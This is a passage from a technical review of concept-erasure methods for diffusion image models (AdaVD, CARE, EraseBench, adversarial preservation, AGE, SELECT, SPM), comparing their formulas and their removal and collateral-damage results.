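This is a sigmoid curve that stays near zero while the similarity is below the threshold $\epsilon$, then rises to its maximum $s$. The parameter $p$ sets how steep the rise is. For characters, styles and celebrities, Wang and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.93$, $p = 100$ and $s = 2$. When the curve reaches 2, the method subtracts twice the token's component along the target, so a token identical to the target ends up pointing the opposite way.

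AdaVD edits only the values and leaves the keys unchanged, as SPEED does. *Uni-AdaVD* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a successor that shares several authors, tested this choice on FLUX with Snoopy as the target. Editing only the values of the text tokens gave an FID of 9.25 for dogs and 16.43 for cats. Editing the keys as well raised these to 78.22 and 88.35, while Snoopy's CLIP score hardly changed (20.10 and 19.95). The paper also found that the subtraction was needed only in the first six of 30 denoising steps.

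### How much of the protection comes from the gate

The table compares how far AdaVD moves a value vector of length one with and without the gate, calculated from the formulas at the published settings.

| Similarity to target | Shift with projection alone | Gate $\delta$ | Shift with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.65 | about $10^{-12}$ | about 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
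| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.76 | 1.67 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Wang and colleagues give the similarity between Mickey and Snoopy as 0.65. The projection alone would shift a vector with that similarity to the target by 65% of its length, and it fully protects only vectors at right angles to the target. The gate reduces the shift to almost nothing, so it provides almost all of AdaVD's protection for a neighbor like Mickey. Above its threshold, the gate does harm, shifting a non-target vector with a similarity of 0.95 nearly twice as far as the projection alone would.

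This kind of gate doesn't require a list of what to protect. Any prompt whose tokens all score well below the threshold produces the same image as before. The gate therefore protects a broader range of content than a null space does, as long as the similarity measure can distinguish the target from its neighbors.

The experiments don't measure the two parts separately. Wang and colleagues varied the gate's settings only in sample images, where a lower threshold removed more of Snoopy but also changed Mickey more, especially at a higher scale. The best numbers come from Zhou and colleagues, who kept the projection and changed only the threshold when erasing Snoopy from FLUX:

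| Threshold | Snoopy CLIP score | Dog FID | Cat FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every layer | 24.99 | 34.56 | 59.63 |
| Set separately for each layer | 20.10 | 9.25 | 16.43 |

Replacing the single threshold with one per layer cut the damage by nearly three-quarters and also improved removal. Normally a lower threshold strengthens removal but does more damage to other concepts. Here both could improve because typical similarities differ between layers, so a single threshold is too high for some and too low for others. Both versions have a gate, so the comparison shows the effect of changing its threshold, not of removing the gate. The per-layer thresholds also bring back some of the reliance on other concepts that AdaVD had avoided, since Zhou and colleagues set them by comparing prompts for the target with prompts for other concepts, such as Mickey.

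### AdaVD's results

In its paper's tests on Stable Diffusion v1.4, AdaVD did very little damage to other content. After it erased Snoopy, Mickey's FID was 5.72, compared with 33.06 for the best of five competing methods and 118.01 for MACE. FID was 8.56 for SpongeBob and 2.32 for dogs. Snoopy's CLIP score fell from 28.51 to 20.28, slightly lower than under MACE (20.78). The FIDs aren't zero, so the gate must have opened at some positions or in some layers even for prompts about other characters.

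Removal is less reliable when a prompt evokes the target through words that don't trigger the gate. The threshold is high enough to leave Mickey intact, so many words that only suggest Van Gogh also fall below it. AdaVD failed to erase Van Gogh's style from a prompt that described *The Starry Night* as a masterpiece in his style. Wang and colleagues attribute this to tokens such as "Starry Night", which are closely tied to the target. Doubling $s$ or adding "Starry Night" as a second target fixed the problem.

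Prompts often imply nudity without naming it, so for this target Uni-AdaVD lowers the threshold on Stable Diffusion v1.4 to 0.43 and the scale to 1, and builds the target's vector from more tokens. A detector flagged nudity 406 times in the unedited model's images, 95 times after AdaVD and 26 times after Uni-AdaVD. The stronger removal preserved other content less well, with an FID on COCO captions of 17.23 for Uni-AdaVD and 11.10 for AdaVD.

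Outside tests had similar results. *ActErase* (2026) reports that AdaVD preserved other objects well but removed targets insufficiently. In its four object tests, the target still appeared 0.2% to 46.3% of the time, while objects that should stay appeared 93.4% to 100% of the time. Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, found that AdaVD stopped every direct request for a garbage truck, but the UnlearnDiffAtk attack recovered the truck in 49.66% of cases, compared with 16.83% for UCE. For Van Gogh, the same attack succeeded less often against AdaVD (48.09%) than against UCE (89.88%). Another attack, CCE, which optimizes a new text embedding instead of searching for words, recovered the truck from AdaVD in 95.46% of cases. That embedding doesn't have to resemble the target's name, so it can probably avoid triggering AdaVD's gate, though CCE also succeeded more than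 90% of the time against most of the other methods tested.

### CARE: a direction corrected for retained concepts

When the gate opens, AdaVD subtracts everything along $t$, including whatever Snoopy has in common with other cartoon characters. Saha and colleagues criticize AdaVD for this, as does *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, which proposes CARE (Covariance-Aware Retained-subspace Erasure) as a remedy. CARE keeps AdaVD's gate but subtracts along a different direction.

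To find the new direction, CARE records the value vectors $b_1, \dots, b_M$ of a few concepts to protect, six by default. It calls them retained anchors, although they aren't replacements for the target, as anchors are in other methods. It then computes

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} b_m b_m^\top + \gamma I, \qquad d = \Sigma^{-1}t$$

and subtracts along $d$ instead of $t$:

$$v' = v - \delta\,\frac{d \cdot v}{d \cdot d}\,d$$

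As in UCE's formula, the inverse shrinks the parts of $t$ that lie along the retained concepts, leaving mainly what distinguishes the target from them. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* calls the sum a covariance, but the formula doesn't subtract the mean. The method needs this, because the sum then includes in full any feature that every retained anchor shares, such as having a human face.

The shrinkage parameter $\gamma$ controls how strong the correction is. When $\gamma$ is very large, the identity matrix dominates the sum, $d$ points the same way as $t$, and CARE becomes AdaVD. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, $d$ becomes the part of $t$ perpendicular to all the retained anchors. Subtracting along $d$ then leaves the anchors exactly unchanged, the same condition SPEED imposes on its weight changes.

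### A worked example

In this example, the target is $t = (1, 0)$, the one retained anchor is $b = (0.8, 0.6)$, $\gamma = 0.2$, and the gate is set to $\delta = 1$. Raw subtraction sets the first coordinate of every vector to zero. The target becomes $(0, 0)$ and the anchor becomes $(0, 0.6)$, a change of 0.8 in the anchor.

For CARE,

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.84 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.56 \end{pmatrix}$$

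and $d = \Sigma^{-1}t \approx (2.33, -2)$. Scaled to length one, that is $(0.76, -0.65)$. The anchor's component along it is $0.8 \times 0.76 - 0.6 \times 0.65 \approx 0.22$, so the anchor changes by 0.22. The target loses a component of 0.76, and what remains is $(0.42, 0.49)$, with 65% of the original length.

| Shrinkage $\gamma$ | Retained anchor changes by | Target's length left |
|---|---|---|
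| Near 0 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 72% |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 65% |
| 1 | 0.55 | 33% |
| Very large (raw subtraction) | 0.80 | 0% |

For judging the erasure, the remainder's direction matters more than its length, which is still 65% of the original. The vector $(0.42, 0.49)$ has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the retained anchor and only 0.65 with the target. CARE has removed what distinguished the target from the anchor and left what they share. If this carries over to real images, a prompt for an erased character should tend to produce something like the characters on the protected list.

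If CARE uses the published scale of 2, as AdaVD does, the target moves to about $(-0.15, 0.99)$, with almost nothing left along its old direction. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* proves that the update is the smallest change that reduces the component along $d$ by the required amount, but the proof assumes a gate between 0 and 1, and a scale of 2 goes outside that range.

The gate also prevents a side effect of null-space edits. An unlisted concept at $(0, 1)$ has nothing in common with the target, so raw subtraction wouldn't change it. CARE's corrected direction tilts toward this concept and would shift it by 0.65 if the gate were open. But CARE still computes the gate from the raw target $t$, whose similarity to the concept is zero, so the gate stays shut and the concept is unchanged.

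### CARE against AdaVD

The table gives each target's CLIP score and the average FID of the other concepts tested with it, when CARE and AdaVD erased one concept at a time.

| Target | Target's CLIP score: unedited | AdaVD | CARE | Others' average FID: AdaVD | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy | 28.51 | 20.28 | 19.42 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| Van Gogh | 29.21 | 24.87 | 23.63 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| Picasso | 29.06 | 26.99 | 26.99 | 6.1 | 4.7 |
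| Monet | 29.02 | 26.30 | 24.58 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| Bruce Lee | 30.77 | 20.67 | 18.42 | 7.8 | 4.7 |
| Marilyn Monroe | 27.70 | 19.87 | 17.73 | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| Melania Trump | 29.80 | 23.28 | 21.90 | 6.6 | 5.4 |

CARE did less damage on average in every case and removed the target at least as well. The largest improvement was for Tom Cruise, whose FID fell from 13.11 to 5.89 when Bruce Lee was the target. FID rose slightly for two concepts, from 8.36 to 8.59 for Andy Warhol when Van Gogh was the target, and from 6.52 to 6.85 for Anne Hathaway when Melania Trump was the target.

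CARE's results are mixed when it erases several targets. When it erased Snoopy and Mickey together, Mickey's CLIP score was 22.55, compared with 19.93 under AdaVD and 26.57 before any edit, so his removal was clearly weaker. Snoopy's removal was slightly better than under AdaVD, with a score of 19.45 against 20.29. Adding SpongeBob as a third target left Mickey at 22.56, while SpongeBob's score fell to 18.40, below AdaVD's 20.34. This suggests that Mickey's weaker removal has more to do with Mickey himself than with the number of targets. He may share more with the retained anchors than the other two do, but no experiment erased him alone, so the cause remains uncertain.

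For this comparison, *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* ran only CARE and copied the figures for all the other methods from AdaVD's paper. Both papers used Stable Diffusion v1.4, the same sampler and 30 steps, but differences in software or random seeds could account for part of a gap of one or two FID points. The gain for Tom Cruise is better supported, because the ablations include an AdaVD baseline in the same reduced test as CARE. In that test, his FID fell from 11.72 to 6.53.

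CARE's CLIP and FID scores for SpongeBob are hard to reconcile when only Snoopy is erased. SpongeBob's CLIP score fell from 27.30 to 22.74, about as low as under MACE (23.33), yet its FID was 7.42 under CARE and 111.90 under MACE. An FID of 7.42 suggests that the images stayed close to the originals, which makes a CLIP drop of more than four points very unlikely. Mickey's CLIP score also fell, from 26.50 to 23.92. When CARE erased Snoopy and Mickey together, SpongeBob's CLIP score was a normal 27.24. One of the two columns probably contains an error. If it is the FID column, CARE preserves characters less well than the table suggests.

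### The ablations

The first ablation varied $\gamma$ on two celebrities, with another celebrity to measure the damage.

| $\gamma$ | CLIP score of target: Bruce Lee | Melania Trump | FID of bystander: Tom Cruise (Lee erased) | Anne Hathaway (Trump erased) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 30.0 | 29.5 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| 0.10 | 30.0 | 29.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 0.20 | 17.2 | 21.6 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| 0.50 | 17.3 | 21.2 | 7.6 | 5.6 |
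| 1.00 | 17.7 | 21.0 | 10.1 | 5.3 |
| AdaVD | 19.0 | 22.3 | 11.7 | 6.9 |

At 0.05 and 0.10, the method barely erases anything. Both targets score almost as high as in the unedited model, so the low FIDs in those rows mean little. From 0.20 upward, removal works, and Tom Cruise's FID rises toward AdaVD's, as the theory predicts.

The theory doesn't predict such a sudden jump between $\gamma = 0.10$ and $0.20$. The direction $d$ changes smoothly with $\gamma$, and in the worked example the same increase reduces the remaining share of the target only from 72% to 65%. The jump may occur because a face stops being recognizable below some threshold, but that alone wouldn't explain why both celebrities cross it in the same narrow interval. The default of 0.20 is just above a setting at which the method fails, so a new target might need a higher value. The experiments with characters used 0.5.

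The second ablation changed which concepts CARE protected while it erased Bruce Lee. The default anchors, kept separate from the target, gave a CLIP score of 17.19 for Bruce Lee and an FID of 6.53 for Tom Cruise. Random and unrelated anchors did worse, and anchors related to the target did worst, with 22.88 and 9.98. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* says removal was weaker with related anchors because the protected directions include much of what makes the target distinctive. In the two-dimensional example, an anchor almost identical to the target would leave hardly anything to subtract. That doesn't explain why Tom Cruise's images also changed more. Protecting a concept very close to the target turns $d$ sharply away from $t$, and the subtraction may then have altered features that he has and the anchors lack.

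The number of anchors had little effect. With two anchors, the CLIP score was 17.96 and the FID was 6.13. With four to ten, the CLIP score ranged from 16.44 to 17.34 and the FID from 5.72 to 6.53.

PARSE, the method of Saha and colleagues, resembles CARE in the limit where $\gamma$ is zero. It removes the part of the target's directions that lies in the span of the retained directions, then projects out the remainder without a gate. Adding this step to the rest of PARSE lowered FID from 15.20 to 14.24 when the target was nudity, almost matching the unedited model's 14.23. For Van Gogh and the garbage truck, it lowered FID by only about 0.1. The retained set averages about 40,000 vocabulary tokens. Using the full span of so many vectors would leave nothing to erase, as happens in SPEED when the list is too long, so the implementation presumably keeps only the main directions.

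### Why the edit can be switched off

AdaVD and CARE change only the program that runs the model, so the original weight file can still be used to draw Snoopy. Anyone who has that file can load it into ordinary image-generation software, which doesn't include the subtraction, and generate the erased concept without a special prompt or any training. Run-time erasure therefore suits a company that keeps the weights on its own servers and accepts only prompts from users, but it is no use for a model that people download.

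A weight edit such as UCE or SPEED overwrites the original weights. To recover the erased concept, someone who has only the edited file has to find an adversarial prompt, retrain the model or get the original weights elsewhere. Those weights are easy to get for a public model like Stable Diffusion v1.4, but not for a model whose owner never released them.

Part of AdaVD could be made permanent. With $\delta$ fixed at 1, the subtraction is the same linear operation for every token, so a developer could build it into the value matrix:

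$$W_V' = \left(I - \frac{t\,t^\top}{t \cdot t}\right)W_V$$

*Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* folds a similar projection into the key and value weights once, which adds nothing to the running time. AdaVD's gate can't be folded in this way because it depends on how similar each token is to the target. That makes the operation nonlinear, so no fixed matrix can reproduce it. The gate therefore has to be computed while the model runs, and it provides most of AdaVD's protection for neighbors.

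Because these methods work at run time, the model's operator can add a target within seconds, remove it later, or apply different lists of targets to different users. Each list starts from the original weights, so edits don't accumulate as they do when SPEED processes requests one after another. When 40 targets were erased at once, sample images of unrelated concepts stayed nearly the same, though Wang and colleagues point out small changes in Pooh Bear's hands and mouth.

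Subtracting the target's direction while the model runs slows generation. In a test with ten targets, AdaVD took 1.8 seconds per image and MACE took 0.9. CARE adds less than 1% to AdaVD's time. MACE first needed 535 seconds of preparation and training, while AdaVD needed 4, so MACE takes less total time only after about 590 images.

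## Which concepts to protect: the EraseBench test of retain lists

UCE, SPEED and CARE all require someone to choose which concepts to protect. The choice would matter less if a short retain set also protected nearby concepts, and it would be easier if people could predict which concepts an edit will damage. EraseBench, a benchmark published in 2025 by Amara and colleagues at Google and two universities, shows that this damage is hard to predict. The paper also includes a small experiment on the effect of changing the retain set.

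### How EraseBench works

EraseBench covers more than 100 concepts. Amara and colleagues asked language models for concepts that are easy to confuse with a given target, drew others from the ImageNet hierarchy and took painters from the WikiArt collection. People then threw out anything that existing generators couldn't draw well. Most targets have paraphrases, which should disappear with the target ("kitten" and "tabby" for "cat"), and similar concepts, which should stay ("tiger" and "lynx"). The benchmark covers four kinds of relation:

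- objects that look alike, such as a bee and a wasp
- artists with similar styles, such as Monet and Pissarro
- members of one category, such as a goldfish and a guppy (the paper calls this relation "subset-superset")
- "binomial" pairs that people name together, such as lock and key

The tests covered five erasure methods: ESD, UCE, MACE, Receler and AdvUnlearn. AdvUnlearn trains against adversarial prompts and uses COCO captions as its retain set. Amara and colleagues kept each method's default retain set and used the empty prompt wherever a method needed an anchor. They wrote more than ten prompts per concept, generated ten images for each prompt and classified them with CLIP. The table gives the percentage of images in which CLIP recognized the concept, which should be low only in the last column.

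| Method | Similar objects | Similar artists | Paired objects | Erased objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 | 86.5 |
| ESD | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 | 24.5 |
| UCE | 82.7 | 61.0 | 86.1 | 41.8 |
| Receler | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 | 8.1 |
| MACE | 66.4 | 49.2 | 70.7 | 15.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 | 8.7 |

Erasing an artist's style did the most damage to the styles of similar artists, and Receler eliminated two-thirds of the recognizable imitations of them. Scores for concepts in the same category as the erased one fell from 92.1% to 66.9% under MACE, 60.1% under AdvUnlearn and 36.7% under Receler. UCE preserved the most other content but was the least effective at removing the target concept.

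Paired objects are the hardest case for anyone writing a retain list, because choosing neighbors by appearance would miss them. A key looks nothing like a lock, but when "lock" was erased, CLIP's accuracy on "key" fell from 98% to 83% under UCE and to 30% under Receler.

In addition to using CLIP, Amara and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 answer questions about the images for four of the targets. On questions about whether an object was present, with prompts for something similar to the target, the unedited model scored 89.0%, AdvUnlearn 83.1%, UCE 80.3% and MACE 67.1%. UCE's lead over AdvUnlearn therefore depends on the measure. Eleven people also compared pairs of images of concepts that should have survived. They preferred the unedited model's images to UCE's for overall quality and found fewer distortions in them, so even the method that preserves the most does visible damage.

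### What erasing "cat" did to other animals

The results for a single target, again given as CLIP's recognition rates in percent, show how uneven the damage is. The cat and the kitten should disappear, and the rest should stay.

| Method | Cat | Kitten | Tiger | Lynx | Panther | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 84 | 100 |
| ESD | 14 | 29 | 94 | 75 | 42 | 100 |
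| UCE | 47 | 73 | 90 | 69 | 68 | 100 |
| Receler | 5 | 2 | 27 | 12 | 15 | 100 |
| MACE | 7 | 31 | 86 | 69 | 45 | 100 |
| AdvUnlearn | 19 | 87 | 99 | 74 | 77 | 100 |

All five methods left houses and hot-air balloons intact. Among the cat's relatives, ESD and MACE hardly affected tigers but halved the share of recognizable panthers. AdvUnlearn preserved nearly every tiger, but also most of the kittens.

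The neighbor that loses the most accuracy also depends on the erasure method. With "goat" erased, accuracy on sheep fell from 99% to 37% under UCE but only to 95% under AdvUnlearn. Accuracy on ibex fell from 46% to 40% under UCE and to 14% under AdvUnlearn. A retain list based on one method's failures could therefore work poorly for another.

### Adding neighbors to the retain set

Amara and colleagues then erased "cat" with different retain sets. Without a retain set, pictures of the neighboring concepts deteriorated badly. Retaining unrelated concepts (house, elephant and boat) didn't prevent the artifacts, as expected, since erasing "cat" doesn't threaten a concept like house. When they added entangled concepts such as tiger and panther one at a time, the neighbors looked more like themselves again, but distortions remained and the quality stayed below that of the unedited model.

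Erasing the cat concept worked without a retain set, but as the retain set of similar animals grew, cats gradually reappeared in images that should not have contained them.

This evidence is mostly sample images. The paper has no table of scores for the different retain sets, so a developer can't learn from it how much adding a second or fourth neighbor weakens removal.

UCE's formula does predict the same pattern. Suppose there is one target and $m$ retained neighbors, that any two of these embeddings have a similarity of 0.8, and that all the weights are 1. Take one more neighbor that is equally similar to all of them but isn't on the list. The formula shifts this unlisted neighbor by

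$$\frac{1}{m + 2.5}$$

of the change meant for the target, and each listed neighbor by five-sixths of that.

| Neighbors on the list | Target moves | Listed neighbor shifts | Unlisted neighbor shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – | 0.40 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 35% | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 29% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 23% | 0.07 | 0.08 |

A retain set can therefore protect concepts that aren't on it nearly as well as those that are, because it protects the features the neighbors have in common. The target has those features too, so it becomes harder to remove. The unlisted neighbor in this example is a favorable case, because it resembles the listed neighbors as much as it resembles the target. A concept without that resemblance can be damaged more with the list than without it, as the two-dimensional example for UCE showed.

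How much protecting related concepts weakens erasure depends on the method. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* reports that in CARE's ablation, protecting concepts related to Bruce Lee weakened his removal. But when George and colleagues added related concepts to TILDE's training, the method preserved concepts close to Pikachu better and still erased Pikachu almost completely.

Amara and colleagues tried two other remedies. The first was to use a more closely related anchor, such as Post-Impressionism for Van Gogh or "Internet meme" for Grumpy Cat. The model still drew other concepts poorly, though the evidence is again only pictures. The second was to erase the target's paraphrases along with it. This raised the average artifact score for similar objects from 71.9 to 78.3, where higher means fewer defects. Erasing unrelated concepts alongside the target gave 71.4.

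### Which concepts an edit damages most

Many methods protect only a neutral prompt, such as "a photo" or an empty string. Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, tested this choice by erasing a target, generating 200 images for each of a range of other concepts and measuring how far the CLIP scores fell. Erasing "nudity" mostly affected "naked", "men", "women" and "person". Erasing "garbage truck" affected "boat", "car" and "bus". Neutral prompts hardly changed in either case, so a penalty on changing them protects something that was already fairly safe. Many concepts in the CLIP tokenizer's vocabulary were more sensitive than the neutral prompt, which ranked around the middle.

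Much of the same team followed this with a more systematic study. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, took 25 ImageNet classes in five groups of five: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. They erased concepts one at a time, generated 500 images of every class and recorded how often a classifier put the right label among its top five. The damage that erasing $c_t$ does to another concept $c$ is then

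$$\Delta(c_t, c) = G_0(c) - G_{c_t}(c)$$

where $G_0$ is the detection rate before the edit and $G_{c_t}$ the rate after it. The values for all pairs form a graph, with concepts as nodes and damage as the weight of each link.

The graph is sparse, and its strong links are between closely related concepts. Erasing "English springer" clearly hurt generation of the other four dog breeds but left nearly everything else unchanged. Erasing Taylor Swift, Van Gogh, "gun" or "nudity" had little effect on the 25 classes. The pattern held for every kind of anchor tried and on Stable Diffusion v2.1.

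Zhang and colleagues, who developed SELECT, found much the same when they compared anchor types. Neighboring concepts lost six to ten times as much of the original model's response as random unrelated ones, depending on the type of anchor. Because the damage is concentrated near the target, a retain list for one target can leave out most of the model's concepts.

The graph also shows that erasing $A$ can hurt $B$ more than erasing $B$ hurts $A$. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so a retain list ranked by similarity alone will get some cases wrong.

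"Bell cote" (a small housing for church bells) and "oboe" were also exceptions to locality. Images of them got worse whichever concept was erased, even a dog. The original model had drawn both recognizably in only about 60% of images, compared with nearly 100% for most other classes. On v2.1, the two exceptions were "bell cote" and "projector". These concepts are plausibly fragile because the model can only just draw them, so a small disturbance can make them unrecognizable.

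A case in EraseBench may be similar. When "goldfish" was erased, scores for guppies fell from 65% to between 15% and 39%, while scores for clownfish started at 100% and stayed at 95% or above under every method except Receler. A retain list made up of the target's neighbors would never include "oboe" to protect it when "dog" is erased.

### Adversarial preservation: searching for the concept to protect

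Since the affected concepts depend on the target, Bui and colleagues proposed in 2024 to find them during training. Their method, adversarial preservation, solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{c_r \in R}\ \lVert \epsilon_\theta(c_t) - \epsilon_0(a) \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(c_r) - \epsilon_0(c_r) \rVert^2$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ and $\epsilon_0$ are again the edited and original models' noise predictions, $a$ is a neutral anchor and $R$ is everything in the search vocabulary except the target. This is the usual objective with one change. Before each training step, an inner search picks the concept $c_r$ whose prediction has moved furthest from the original, and the step then penalizes that movement. The protected concept can be different at every step, so nobody has to write a list.

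Checking every word at every step would take too long. Bui and colleagues first started from the embedding of "garbage truck" and moved it freely in whatever direction increased the damage, but the search soon collapsed to an embedding that produced only a background in the truck's colors. They got meaningful concepts by giving each word in the vocabulary a weight and adjusting the weights by gradient ascent. Gumbel-Softmax turns the weights into something close to a choice of one word while still allowing gradients to pass through.

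This search was compared with fixed choices of which concept to protect. When the target was "garbage truck", protecting "road" preserved other concepts better than protecting a neutral prompt, and the search did better still. When the target was "nudity", protecting "person" worked much better than protecting a neutral prompt. This is the clearest evidence that the choice of concept matters, because the rest of the method stayed the same.

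Both studies also erased five of ten easily recognized ImageNet classes at once and checked the other five, averaging the results over four splits. The last row shows AGE (Adaptive Guided Erasure), the method from the 2025 study.

| Method | Images free of the erased class | Other classes recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.0% | 78.0% |
| ESD | 95.5% | 41.2% |
| UCE | 100% | 23.4% |
| Concept Ablation | 98.4% | 44.2% |
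| MACE | 99.3% | 47.4% |
| Adversarial preservation | 98.6% | 55.2% |
| AGE | 98.1% | 73.6% |

Adversarial preservation kept 11 points more accuracy than Concept Ablation, but each method's result varied by about 10 points across the four splits. The gap is more convincing when the right label only has to be among the classifier's top five, where adversarial preservation scored 79.9% and Concept Ablation 66.5%. On painters, adversarial preservation removed the target's style better than UCE, with a lower CLIP score (21.57 against 24.47), but changed other artists' pictures slightly more.

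A weakness of the objective is that $R$ excludes only the target itself. "Naked" is among the concepts that change most when "nudity" is erased, so the search could end up protecting a synonym of the target. Removal was still effective in the nudity test, where a detector found exposed body parts in 3.64% of images, compared with 5.32% under ESD. However, the edited model still drew bare feet, and Bui and colleagues suggest that when the search protected concepts like "person", it protected feet too.

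AGE deals with synonyms by searching for a single concept that serves as both the anchor and the protected concept:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{a}\ \lVert \epsilon_\theta(c_t) - \epsilon_0(a) \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(a) - \epsilon_0(a) \rVert^2$$

A synonym of the target makes the first part small, so the maximization tends to avoid synonyms. The second part favors concepts that the edit disturbs, which are usually close relatives of the target. The selected concept can be a blend of several words. Bui and colleagues had tested anchors by hand and found that the best one is a close relative, such as another breed of spaniel for "English springer". A synonym did even less damage but barely erased the target, while an unrelated concept did about as much damage as an empty prompt.

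AGE kept 18 points more than adversarial preservation in the table. The main difference between the two is that AGE also searches for the anchor, the concept that the target turns into. The choice of anchor may therefore matter at least as much as the choice of concepts to protect.

### SELECT: protecting the target's siblings

SELECT chooses both the anchor and the retain list before the edit, so it can work with existing methods such as SPEED and MACE. It uses a language model to generate siblings of the target, which are concepts from the same parent category that can't be the same thing as the target, such as "dog" and "raccoon" for "cat". It then sorts these siblings using two scores.

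The first score removes siblings that call up the same associations as the target. BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, completes sentences like "A key visual cue of cat is ___", and SELECT compares how strongly the sibling and the target evoke the same words. The other score measures how natural a prompt still sounds when the sibling replaces the target:

$$\text{CoS}(a, c_t) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \frac{\text{PPL}(p)}{\text{PPL}(p[c_t \to a])}$$

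Here $P$ is a set of prompts that mention the target, and PPL is perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model. The sibling with the highest score becomes the anchor, and the next few become the retain list. For "cat", the anchor is "dog" and the list is raccoon, lion, tiger, bear and wolf.

Neither score estimates how much erasure would damage a sibling concept, which SPEED's filter and adversarial preservation are designed to do. Of the four animals in EraseBench that are similar to a cat, the cat list includes only the tiger and omits the lynx, cheetah and panther. For "dog", SELECT protects a zebra but not a fox or a jackal.

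Zhang and colleagues tested nine targets with SPEED. The baselines used a fixed anchor and a retain list of random concepts, such as a piano and a toaster when the target was "cat".

| Anchor and retain list | Target still recognized | Siblings recognized | Unrelated concepts recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt, random list | 45.9% | 91.4% | 94.6% |
| "Ground", random list | 35.6% | 91.6% | 94.6% |
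| SELECT | 0.5% | 92.5% | 97.0% |

SELECT made removal far stronger and kept slightly more of everything else, but we can infer little from this about the retain list, because the anchor changed at the same time. The effects of the list and the anchor are easier to separate where the baseline had already removed the target. When "pig" was erased with an empty anchor, 1.5% of images still showed a pig, and CLIP recognized the siblings in 87.6%. With SELECT, which had the cow, goat, donkey, llama and alpaca on its retain list, CLIP recognized the siblings in 85.6%, so naming them brought no visible benefit in this case. The only comparison of SELECT with and without its retain list is visual.

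Protecting siblings also conflicts with erasure when many targets are alike. To erase 100 celebrities, SELECT would have to protect people who resemble them, some of whom are also targets. Zhang and colleagues therefore dropped the sibling lists for celebrities and painters and used a fixed list of 100 retained names. The new anchors alone cut the share of erased celebrities recognized after SPEED from 24.2% to 12.7%, while recognition of the retained ones fell from 89.3% to 88.7%.

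### Concepts on no list

None of these studies puts only some of a target's close neighbors on a retain list and then reports separate scores for the listed and unlisted ones. SELECT's paper names no test siblings beyond those on its retain lists, so its scores probably cover only protected concepts. EraseBench's experiment could have provided this comparison, but it has no scores.

Two experiments offer partial evidence that a retain list can protect concepts that aren't on it. Gandikota and colleagues found that a longer retain list for UCE also protected unlisted artists, but they didn't single out the painters who most resembled the erased ones. In the test by Mansi and colleagues, unlisted COCO concepts did no worse than listed ones, but the work on locality suggests that such everyday concepts would have survived without the list. Both results fit the calculation above, in which protection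 spreads to concepts that resemble the listed ones, but neither shows that listing one concept, such as the tiger, protects a close neighbor, such as the lynx.

Lists of neighbors tend to miss some kinds of concept, including broader categories and combinations. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) points out that as a model loses more concepts of one kind, it often gets worse at drawing the category they belong to. SELECT can't protect that category, because its instructions to the language model rule out broader terms. In experiments by Saha and colleagues, a model lost the ability to draw blue chairs when "blue couch" was erased, and a few colors, sizes and materials can produce thousands of such phrases.

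Developers can lengthen the retain list, but it can't cover everything users will ask for, and with some methods a longer list reduces how much of the target can be erased. *RASteer* (2026), which presents a method that steers the model's activations while it runs, acknowledges both problems. The method may still damage concepts that its retain set represents poorly, and when the target overlaps heavily with the retained concepts, protecting them leaves little of the target to remove.

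People also disagree about which concepts belong on the retain list. EraseBench treats "kitten" as another name for the target "cat", so erasure fails if the model can still generate kittens. Wang and colleagues count "kitten" among the cat's neighbors, along with the lynx and the tiger, so their test counts the same result as a success.

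## SPM and MACE: a separate adapter for each erased concept

Methods that edit a model's weights need retain lists because the edited weights affect every prompt. Developers can instead freeze the original weights and put each erasure in a separate small adapter. An inactive adapter does no damage, since the rest of the model is unchanged, and a developer can add or remove one target without redoing the others. SPM keeps its adapters separate permanently, while MACE merges them into the weights after training and loses much of this isolation.

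### SPM's one-dimensional adapter

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, attach what they call a concept-SemiPermeable Membrane (SPM) to a layer that would otherwise compute $Wx$:

$$y = Wx + (v_{\text{reg}}^\top x)\,v_{\text{sig}}$$

The dot product $v_{\text{reg}}^\top x$ measures how strongly the input triggers the adapter, and $v_{\text{sig}}$ is the direction in which the output moves. This is a LoRA of rank one, so for a 320 by 768 matrix it has 1,088 numbers. Lyu and colleagues insert these adapters throughout the denoising network, not just in cross-attention, which increases the model's size by about 0.05%. In a test on Mickey Mouse, adapters of rank two, four or eight did no better.

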